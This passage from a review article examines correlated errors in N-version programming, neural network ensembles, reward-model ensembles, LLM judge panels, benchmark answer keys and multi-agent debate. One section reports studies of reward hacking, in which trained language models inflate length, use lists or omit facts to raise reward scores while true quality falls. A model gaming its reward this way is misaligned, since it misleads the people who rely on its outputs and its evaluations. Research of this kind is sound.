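However, programs that share a fault do not always fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many coincident failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. Inspecting components for identical defects would therefore miss much of the dependence between them.

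Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985 that requires no contact between the programmers: some inputs are hard for everyone. The reasoning is the same as for voters facing questions of unequal difficulty. If θ(x) is the chance that a newly written program fails on input x, two programs fail together with probability

p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate. If every input were equally hard, only p² would remain.

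In the experiment, the average probability p that a program failed on an input was about 700 in a million. If failures were independent, a pair of programs would fail together on about 0.5 inputs in a million (p²). The average pair failed together on about 13 in a million. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, nearly all of these joint failures come from some inputs being harder than others. Yet the error correlation ρ is only about 0.02. When failures are rare, even a correlation this small can account for almost all joint failures.

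Voting still helped. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a vote among three failed on about 0.004%, roughly 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001%.

The results provoked a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students. They argued that the programs were small classroom exercises, that 200 test cases were too few, and that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a study of their own in which identical faults were rare.

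Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The study with few identical faults counted faults without testing whether failures coincided, and its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for programs to differ. The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics. The team collected 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. A vote among three of these programs failed on 0.02% of inputs, compared with 0.6% for a single program.

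Some of the criticism is valid, because most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their courses and the programs were far smaller than most real control systems. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their problem, and that predictions that assume it may be too optimistic.

US aviation rules effectively allowed critical systems at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately built programs fail independently at this level of reliability.

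Interest in the method has recently revived. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many programs from one specification, now that language models make each version easy to produce. If a single model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Several networks or one larger network

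A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks that have the same design and training data but differ in random details, such as their starting weights or the order of the training examples. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier findings that single networks are usually overconfident, while ensembles tend to be well calibrated, meaning that answers they give with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Deep ensembles also tend to be more accurate than single networks.

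Training each member of an ensemble on a different sample of the data should make the members disagree more, but the ensemble is usually less accurate than one whose members are all trained on the full data. A network trained on less data makes more errors, which can outweigh the benefit of disagreement.

The gains from ensembles might come from having several models or simply from having more parameters. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Abe and colleagues that compared ensembles with single larger networks, for example four image classifiers with one network four times as wide. The ensembles and the larger networks made closely matching predictions on both familiar and changed images, and the larger networks were as robust as the ensembles.

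Dern and colleagues prove a similar result for random feature models, a simplified type of network. The first layer computes D random functions of the input, which stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. If D exceeds the number of training examples, the model is overparameterised and can fit every example exactly. They show that the average of infinitely many overparameterised models makes the same prediction, on every input, as one infinitely wide model.

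This means that each model's prediction equals that of the infinitely wide model plus a random deviation, and that the deviations average to zero. With M members, the expected squared error on an input is therefore

(error of the infinitely wide model)² + σ²/M

where σ² is the variance of the deviations. The first term is a shared bias that averaging cannot touch. A single model with M times as many features has about the same expected error, because widening a model shrinks its deviations at roughly the same rate as averaging does.

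The theorem depends on several conditions:

- All members train on the same data and differ only in their random features.
- The models predict numbers and minimise squared error.
- Training has no penalty on large weights. With a small penalty the equivalence is approximate, and the gap grows at most in proportion to the penalty.
- The features rarely take extreme values, and they are varied enough to fit any set of training answers.

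Averaging models that are too small to fit their training data, unlike averaging larger ones, has an effect similar to penalising large weights. This can improve predictions in a way that enlarging a single model does not.

Real networks also train their early layers, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. In tests of predicting California house prices, however, ensembles of ordinary networks had about the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

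The result also means that disagreement in the random feature model measures how far a typical member's prediction would move if the member were made infinitely wide. Engineers often treat disagreement instead as a sign that the models were trained on too little data of a certain kind. But if the infinitely wide model is badly wrong about some input, large members will agree closely on roughly the same wrong value.

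### When disagreement predicts error

Jiang and colleagues found a way to estimate a network's error rate without knowing the correct answers. They trained the same design of image classifier twice and counted how often the two networks gave different labels to new images. This disagreement rate was close to each network's error rate. The table shows averages over 100 networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes.

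| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The disagreement rate need not match the error rate. Two networks that are each wrong on a third of images could disagree on anything from none to two thirds of them, depending on how much their errors overlap. The match implies considerable overlap. For the networks that differed only in their starting weights, at least 54% of one network's errors must fall on images that the other misclassified, compared with 34% if their errors were independent.

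Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected disagreement rate equals the expected error rate if the ensemble is calibrated in a particular sense. Suppose there are two classes, cats and dogs, and consider all the images that a share q of the networks would label "cat". Calibration requires that a share q of these images really are cats. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image if one says "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability

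q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

A randomly chosen network is wrong if it says "dog" when the image shows a cat, or the reverse. The probability of this is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also the probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree. If q is 0.9, meaning that 90% of the networks say "cat", both rates are 18%. The two rates are equal for every value of q, so they are also equal across all the images together. If calibration is imperfect, they differ by at most the calibration error.

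When q is 1, the condition requires that any image all the networks call a cat really is a cat, so the theorem assumes that unanimous answers are never wrong. If every network calls a sketch of a horse a dog, their disagreement on that sketch is zero even though all of them are wrong.

The researchers also trained networks on one style of image and tested them on others, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. When the networks had first trained on a large general collection of images, the two rates roughly matched for most combinations of styles. They did not match when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

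Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires the correct answers, which could be used to measure the error directly. The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from familiar data. They tested this assumption with 25 image classifiers. Calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, even on familiar images, and worsened further on images from another source. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest when the networks disagree more or the data is unfamiliar, which is when a user would most want to rely on it.

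In their experiment, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, although the two were not equal. This result supports the observed pattern more than the theory offered to explain it. Disagreement may still be useful for ranking sets of inputs by difficulty, even where it is not a reliable estimate of the error rate.

### Reward models under optimisation

In the tests so far, nobody deliberately chose inputs that the models got wrong. Reward models face a harder test. Developers train them on human judgments to score a language model's outputs, then select the highest-scoring outputs or train the language model to produce more like them. Both processes favour outputs that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking.

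An ensemble of reward models should reduce the problem, but the variance formula shows why it may leave the worst part, the mistakes that all its members share. Suppose a system chooses among many outputs of equal true quality, and the models' scoring errors are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ = 0.4. A single model's errors have variance 1, of which 0.4 comes from shared mistakes. Averaging ten models' scores reduces the variance to 0.46, but 0.4 of that is still shared. The output with the highest average score is overrated by about a third less than the output a single model scores highest. But shared mistakes now account for 87% of the remaining overrating, up from 40%, so the ensemble's members will tend to agree in overrating that output.

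Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models. They trained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch, then turned each copy into five reward models, using different random seeds at both stages. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Their scores differed much more on outputs that had been selected for a high score or produced by a model trained to get one, especially between reward models built from different T5 copies.

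The researchers then used reward models to pick the best of many summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one taken from the language model without selection.

| What scored the summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one original copy | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from five original copies | 90.0% |

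Training the models separately from the start gave more than twice the gain of varying only the last stage of training. Four ways of combining the scores, including some that penalised disagreement, gave broadly similar results.

Even the more varied ensembles failed to stop several kinds of reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only 8% of the human-preferred answers in the data were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the post. When a model was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids mistakes by giving less information. Penalising disagreement cannot prevent these changes, because all the reward models gave higher scores to them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the outputs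 far from the data the reward models had learned from, where they all made similar errors.

The amount of reward hacking detected also depended on which model was the judge. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the smaller ones. PaLM 2, a different language model that was not trained on those preferences, detected more reward hacking. A judge that shares training data with the models it evaluates can overstate how well they did.

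Later work supports the same account. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if reward models have no shared bias, training against a growing ensemble of them leads towards the behaviour that the true reward would produce. If they share a bias, training converges towards the behaviour that their biased average rewards. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have also tried ensembles that save computation by attaching several scoring layers to a single network. Ensembles whose members each had their own small adjustments throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than these did.

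*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used evaluators from different developers, which might be more independent than copies of T5. It trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics without using correct answers. The reward was the average approval of four evaluators, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The four evaluators may have shared a weakness, or training may have exploited different weaknesses in each. One evaluator was also the model being trained, so the panel was not entirely separate from what it judged.

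Disagreement can therefore reveal only some reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes it as informative about errors peculiar to each judge, but not about errors they all share. The same paper notes that Gleave and Irving, in 2022, found no benefit from using disagreement between language reward models to choose new training examples. Krogh and Vedelsby's networks had benefited from this method, but their task was simple and the networks had separate starting points. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Gleave and Irving attributed their result to building every reward model from the same pretrained network.

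### Three prompts for one model

Varying the input can help even when a single model gives all the votes. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash listen to recordings of city council meetings and decide whether each speaker was an official or a member of the public. They gave it three kinds of context:

- **Fixed examples:** five labelled clips from a standard pool. The model was right about 84.7% of speakers.
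- **Nearby speakers:** clips of the four people who spoke closest in time, with labels from the model's own earlier pass. It was right about 86.7%.
- **Neighbouring clips:** the clips just before and after the speaker's, with labels produced by the nearby-speakers method. It was right about 85.2%.

A majority vote among the three matched the human listeners' labels for 87.7% of the 1,761 labelled speakers. It was clearly more accurate than fixed examples and neighbouring clips, but its lead of one percentage point over nearby speakers could be due to chance (p = 0.097). The researchers chose the voting rule using the same labelled speakers, though this seems to have mattered little. The vote scored 87.4% on a random half of the meetings held out as a check, and 87.8% on the other half.

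If the three methods had erred independently, the vote would have been right 94.3% of the time. The precision and recall figures that Liu and colleagues report imply that any two methods were both wrong on about 8% to 9% of speakers, compared with about 2% under independence, and that their error correlation ρ was a little over 0.5. By the same calculation, all three were wrong on about 6.7% of speakers. This overlap is not surprising, since the same model processed the same voice each time and one method used labels from another.

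| Vote | Share of speakers | Majority is right | Share if errors were independent | Majority would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 82% | 92% | 63% | 99.5% |
| 2–1 | 18% | 68% | 37% | 86% |

Agreement was still informative, because unanimous labels were right much more often than split ones. But unanimous labels were wrong about one time in twelve, compared with about one in two hundred if errors had been independent. A person who checked only the split votes would review 18% of the speakers and find 46% of the majority's errors, missing the rest because those votes were unanimous.

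## How often released models are wrong together

Other researchers have studied released models without changing them. They record which questions each model gets wrong and compare the overlap with what independent errors would produce. These studies can cover hundreds of models, and they measure how often a user who consults several products would find them wrong together. They cannot establish why the errors overlap, because models from one company tend to have similar data, designs and release dates. They also depend on the answer key being right. If the key is wrong about a question, the grader marks every correct answer as an error, and those false errors count as overlap.

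### Matching wrong answers

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using recorded answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). The models date from roughly 2023 to early 2025 and include Meta's Llama 3.1. When both models in a pair were wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, while random wrong answers would match 13% of the time.

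Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options. Two unrelated people who did not know the answers would also match more often than chance.

In a regression, models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often if they had the same developer and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company, which added only 2 points. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both missed, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate did so on about 74%.

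Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even when they look different on the surface. Alternatively, better models may no longer make scattered mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining errors fall on questions with one very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions and two weak models are both marked wrong on 25% of the test, faulty keys account for at most 8% of their shared errors. For two strong models that are both marked wrong on only 4%, faulty keys could account for half.

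The overlap has practical effects whatever its cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes counted as correct. They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been poorly qualified, in which case good recruiters would have rejected them too.

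### A panel of nine judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, released in 2024 and 2025. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The average error correlation ρ between two judges was 0.391, which makes the effective number of votes

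n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. Kohli then simulated each judge's votes independently at those rates, and the majority was right about 94% of the time.

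The results were similar on three other tests. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, models choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two answers.

| Test | ρ | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
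| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, since nobody can identify the best judge without known answers to check against. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so picking a judge at random would have done worse on average than the vote. More complex ways of weighting the votes barely helped. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike (ρ rose to 0.46) and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

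All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. If judges of this quality had been independent, their unanimous labels would almost never have been wrong. The majority was right on 63.1% of the other 681 items, so unanimity was still a useful sign. These figures imply that a person who checked every split vote would have reviewed 68% of the items and found about 90% of the majority's errors.

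All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). They all chose the same wrong label on 29 of these and were divided between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

"Wrong" here means different from the most common label among 100 human annotators. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and some of these may have no clearly correct label. If 45 annotators say "neither" and 40 say "contradicts", it is harsh to count nine models as wrong for matching the 40. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors were answers of "contradiction" where the annotators' label was different. The models may share a broader definition of contradiction than the annotators used.

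However, ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still amounted to 2.67 independent votes. The figure was even lower on RewardBench, which has fixed answers, than on MNLI.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison with models favours people, because the same annotators' labels define the right answer. A large enough sample of those annotators would necessarily match that answer.

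### Problems that every model misses

Chen measured the all-wrong rate β directly, using models available in June 2026. The largest pool had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B.

| Test | Answer format | Models | All wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
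| MATH-Hard | Open | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | Open | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to 3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Open | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

For MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Chen also fitted a Gaussian copula to the errors of every pair of models. It predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the observed rate. With a simpler version of the copula, the prediction was exact for pairs, but the discrepancy grew with the number of models, and for the whole pool the prediction was too low by a factor of about 2.5. A rare shared failure would produce this pattern.

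The 5.2% represents 17 problems out of 330, and a rate of 2.3% would have produced about eight. Faulty answers in the key could account for the excess of about nine. A faulty answer almost guarantees that every model in a pool this large is marked wrong, since a model is marked right only if it makes the same mistake as the key. *ASyMOB* (2025) puts labelling and formatting errors in existing mathematics benchmarks at up to 5–10%, and nine faulty answers here would be less than 3%.

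Chen does not report checking the MATH-500 answer key. The automatic grading may also be wrong. Chen found that an earlier grader had misjudged Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and regraded all the answers. Someone could largely settle the matter by reading the 17 problems and checking whether the strongest models gave the same answer to each.

Faulty answer keys are less likely to affect the programming result, because Chen kept only problems whose accepted solution passed the grader's own tests. All 18 models still failed together on 7.9% of these problems, about three times the rate the simpler copula predicted. Faulty keys are therefore unlikely to explain every joint failure, although this result is based on five problems.

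No GPQA question was missed by every model when the four options were visible, but 10 of 79 were when Chen removed the options to make the questions open-ended. Lucky guesses explain part of this difference. If ten weak models guess among four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time, so a large pool will rarely be all wrong even if no model knows the answer. The open-ended version also used fewer models and relied on five language models as graders. β would have been 3.8% if one grader's approval had been enough, and 24.1% if all five had to approve.

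Models can all get the same question wrong even when it is multiple choice. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro exam, that all 37 models of that period got wrong. On some of these questions the models all chose the same one of the nine wrong options, but on others their answers were about as scattered as random guesses.

### Whether a copula describes real models

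Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use the same kind of copula and find that it describes the errors of real models well. Their examples include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. In the single-factor version described earlier, a model errs when a hidden score falls too low. If every model has accuracy α and any two hidden scores have correlation ρ, even the best way of combining unlimited models on yes-or-no questions has an error rate of

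Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a hidden correlation of 0.5, the error rate cannot fall below 11.7%.

This limit is compatible with Chen's result, because the limit concerns how often the best combined answer is wrong, while β measures how often no model is right. In the copula, β falls towards zero as models are added, but the error limit remains. The papers do disagree about whether a copula captures the most extreme joint failures. This may matter little for Turkmen and colleagues, who want to choose a few models on a limited budget, because the discrepancy Chen found is small for small groups. If the excess on MATH-500 turns out to come from a faulty answer key, the copula may also describe large pools fairly well.

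Turkmen and colleagues also use the correlations to choose models. They add one at a time, each time picking the model that gives the most new information about the right answer. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this did better than picking the most accurate models.

### Sending each question to the right model

A low β means that some model is usually right, but a system still has to work out which one. Chen tested this with 15 models on a mixture of school mathematics, science and general knowledge. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect router would have been right 96.7% of the time. Chen then tried four real routers:

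- A simple classifier based on the words in the question captured 9% of the possible gain, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- A stronger classifier that predicted whether each model would be right did slightly worse than always using the best model.
- A classifier that predicted the best model directly did much worse.
- GPT-5-mini, given a short description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model and so gained nothing.

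Chen concludes that a question's wording gives little indication of which model will be right when the leading ones disagree. The evidence is limited to one pool and 480 questions, which is not much training data for a router. Chen did not train a router on the 67-model pool.

The gain from a perfect router can also overstate what a real router could achieve. On multiple-choice GPQA, the best of 52 models scored 84.6% and a perfect router would have scored 100%. Some of that 15-point gain comes from weak models guessing correctly, which no router could learn to predict.

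Choosing a model by type of task is easier than choosing one for each question. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared leading models of July and August 2026 on fourteen benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.6% of the best score on each benchmark, and switching between it and Claude Fable 5 would have given the best score on all fourteen. That result depends on knowing the scores before choosing a model, but a user can often tell in advance whether a task involves, say, designing a web page or operating a computer terminal.

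### One model asked many times

Asking one model repeatedly is cheaper than consulting several. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested how much repeated sampling helps, using 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The correlation between the correctness of two samples from the same model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. At that average, even unlimited samples are worth only 1.3 independent votes. Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 30 raised voting accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test.

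The right answer was often among the samples but outvoted. On school mathematics, a single sample was right 34% of the time, while at least one of 30 samples was right 54% of the time. Sampling more randomly did not help in the model the researchers tested, because it mostly added different wrong answers.

These figures depend on the prompt, which asked for the answer before the explanation. Two of the models reasoned first anyway. Their samples were less correlated (0.66 on average, compared with 0.81 for the others), and voting among 30 samples improved their scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Nearly all current leading models reason before answering, so repeated sampling may help them more than the overall average suggests.

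A model's agreement with itself is less clearly a good measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples on graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The majority answer was more likely to be correct when a model's samples agreed more, but the rank correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59. Agreement was most useful as a signal for mid-tier models and least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident.

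*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) may help to explain this. It distinguishes errors that vary from sample to sample and errors that a model repeats every time. As models grew larger, the varying errors became much rarer, but the repeated ones stayed about as common or increased. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of a strong model's mistakes. The same study found that repeated errors often differ between models, and that evidence from a second model's internal state made them considerably easier to detect. Another model can therefore be a useful check, even though models share many errors.

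### Three models that nearly always said "buy"

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports the highest correlation. The study covers daily share recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. Zhang counted a "buy" as right if the price rose over roughly the next 20 trading days. On the 177 occasions when all three models made a call and the outcome was known, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as the average single model, while independent models of equal accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

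In over 95% of these three-way calls, all three models recommended buying, and models that make the same call must be right or wrong together. The correlation therefore reflects a shared tendency to recommend buying more than shared mistakes about particular companies.

The method may also exaggerate the agreement. Zhang did not count "hold" as a call, so the comparison left out days when two models output "buy" and the third output "hold". Over the whole period, 27% of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", but hardly any of these came on days when the other two also made a call. The sample covers one market, and its 20-day periods overlap, so it contains much less information than 177 independent tests would.

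### Why the errors overlap

Shared origins are the most obvious explanation. If they were the main cause, models from different developers would make errors much more independently than models from the same developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They trained probes to read from each model's internal state whether it treated a claim as true. The table compares their result with those of the two studies above.

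| Study and test | ρ, same family | ρ, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions (15 models) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro (15 models) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The family effect is consistent but small. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Shared training data remains a plausible explanation for these correlations, because developers probably train on much of the same public text. None of these studies could compare the training data of the leading models, so this explanation is untested.

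Choosing models from different families also did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In Gorbett and colleagues' main test, same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The earlier formula for how often two components are both wrong explains why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared errors more than a more independent one.

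Models may also have learned the same conventions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the six of GPQA's 198 problems on which four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. In one, all four gave an energy per mole while the key gave the same quantity per gram, a difference in units that is hardly a scientific error. In another, they all set up a rotation problem the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Shared habits like these explain the matching answers better than separate arithmetic mistakes would.

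Shared conventions can influence models' labels more when the labels depend on interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why pupils had made mistakes in conversations with a mathematics tutor. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

Hard questions contribute to the correlation, but it is unclear how much. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the MNLI panel and independent judges. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and questions that are hard for models may be easy for people. If a hard question is instead defined as one that many models get wrong, difficulty explains all of the correlation by definition, and we learn nothing about the cause.

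### How many shared errors are really bad labels

Bad labels are common enough to matter. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found them in fifteen benchmarks. In one question, Jake brought 6 balloons to the park and then bought 3 more. The question is how many he brought, and the answer key has 9 instead of 6. Harder tests have errors too. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a review by Epoch AI found them in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics questions. The Leipzig team corrected four answers in its own benchmark during testing, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

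The most direct test suggests that when models give the same answer and are marked wrong, they usually are wrong. After releasing *Physics* (2025), a university-level benchmark, its team looked for cases in which two Qwen models gave the same answer and the grader marked both wrong. They checked 157 of these answers by solving the problems independently, and confirmed that the key was wrong in six, or about 4%. The share of wrong keys would probably be higher for a larger group of stronger models. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), every usable answer from three models contradicted the key on 8.9% of questions about images. The paper treats these questions as candidates for human review, because models that are both wrong often choose the same wrong option.

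*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gives the same advice for cases where seven runs agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. Its researchers checked three such questions by hand. They found independent evidence that the key was wrong for one, the second was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a larger effect on rough numerical estimates, such as the number of a person's ancestors. The average correlation between different models' errors was 0.63 on all the questions and 0.41 after they removed those with implausible reference values. They treated a reference value as implausible if it was more than a thousand times larger or smaller than the models' median estimate. This also removes questions on which the reference value is right and the models are badly wrong together, so bad reference values probably explain less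 of the correlation than the drop suggests.

Gorbett and colleagues detected shared errors without an answer key by asking models to judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. In one setting, this proved that at least 11% of the claims two models jointly accepted were false. The true figure was 37%. The method undercounts errors because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one does not contradict itself.

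### Combinations that beat the best single model

When models differ in quality, their majority vote is usually less accurate than the best model alone. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, voting lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 points on easier ones, because weaker models outvoted the strongest. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same with five models chosen for how well they worked together. The five models' vote was right 83.2% of the time, while gpt-oss-20b alone was right 86.8% of the time.

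Averaging scores may not reduce errors even when the models are of similar quality. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), averaging the scores of GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen produced 156 errors on about 1,000 student answers, compared with 154 for GPT alone. All three models were wrong on 89 answers, compared with about four expected if their errors were independent.

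On questions with right and wrong answers, voting among different models helped most clearly when Chen chose models of similar accuracy whose errors overlapped less. On MMLU-Pro, votes among three different models beat votes among three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the repeated samples. The gain ranged from 1 to 5 points across the 60 ways of dividing the samples. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

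Combining models gave a larger gain on numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined one estimate from each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The combined estimate was typically off by 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best single model. When the same five models voted on questions with right and wrong answers, they did 2.5 points worse than the best of them. Estimates that are too high can cancel those that are too low, but voting cannot turn two wrong answers into a right one.

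## Experiments in which models debate or judge in panels

Many systems let models read one another's answers, or pass one group's result to another model. This can correct errors, but it can also make the models' errors more alike and hide their disagreements from whoever reads the final answer.

### What each design passes on

In the simplest design, a panel of models votes and reports the result. In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or more rounds before a final vote.

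*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third design. The models in the first layer each write an answer. Those in the next layer read all these answers and write new ones, and a single model writes the final answer. Unlike a mixture of experts, a mixture of agents has no router, and every model works on every question.

| Design | What the next stage receives | What it does not receive |
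|---|---|---|
| Panel that reports a verdict | One label | The margin and the dissenters' reasons |
| Panel that reports its vote count | The votes for each label | Who dissented and why |
| Debate | The other models' latest answers, usually with reasons | Earlier answers, if the final vote counts only the last round |
| Mixture of agents | The full text of the previous layer's answers | Answers from earlier layers, unless a later model repeats them |

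Reporting the count preserves the result of a single vote by all the voters and takes almost no extra communication. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in a model of nine voters who report through three group leaders, each leader needs only two bits to report a count, compared with one bit for a verdict.

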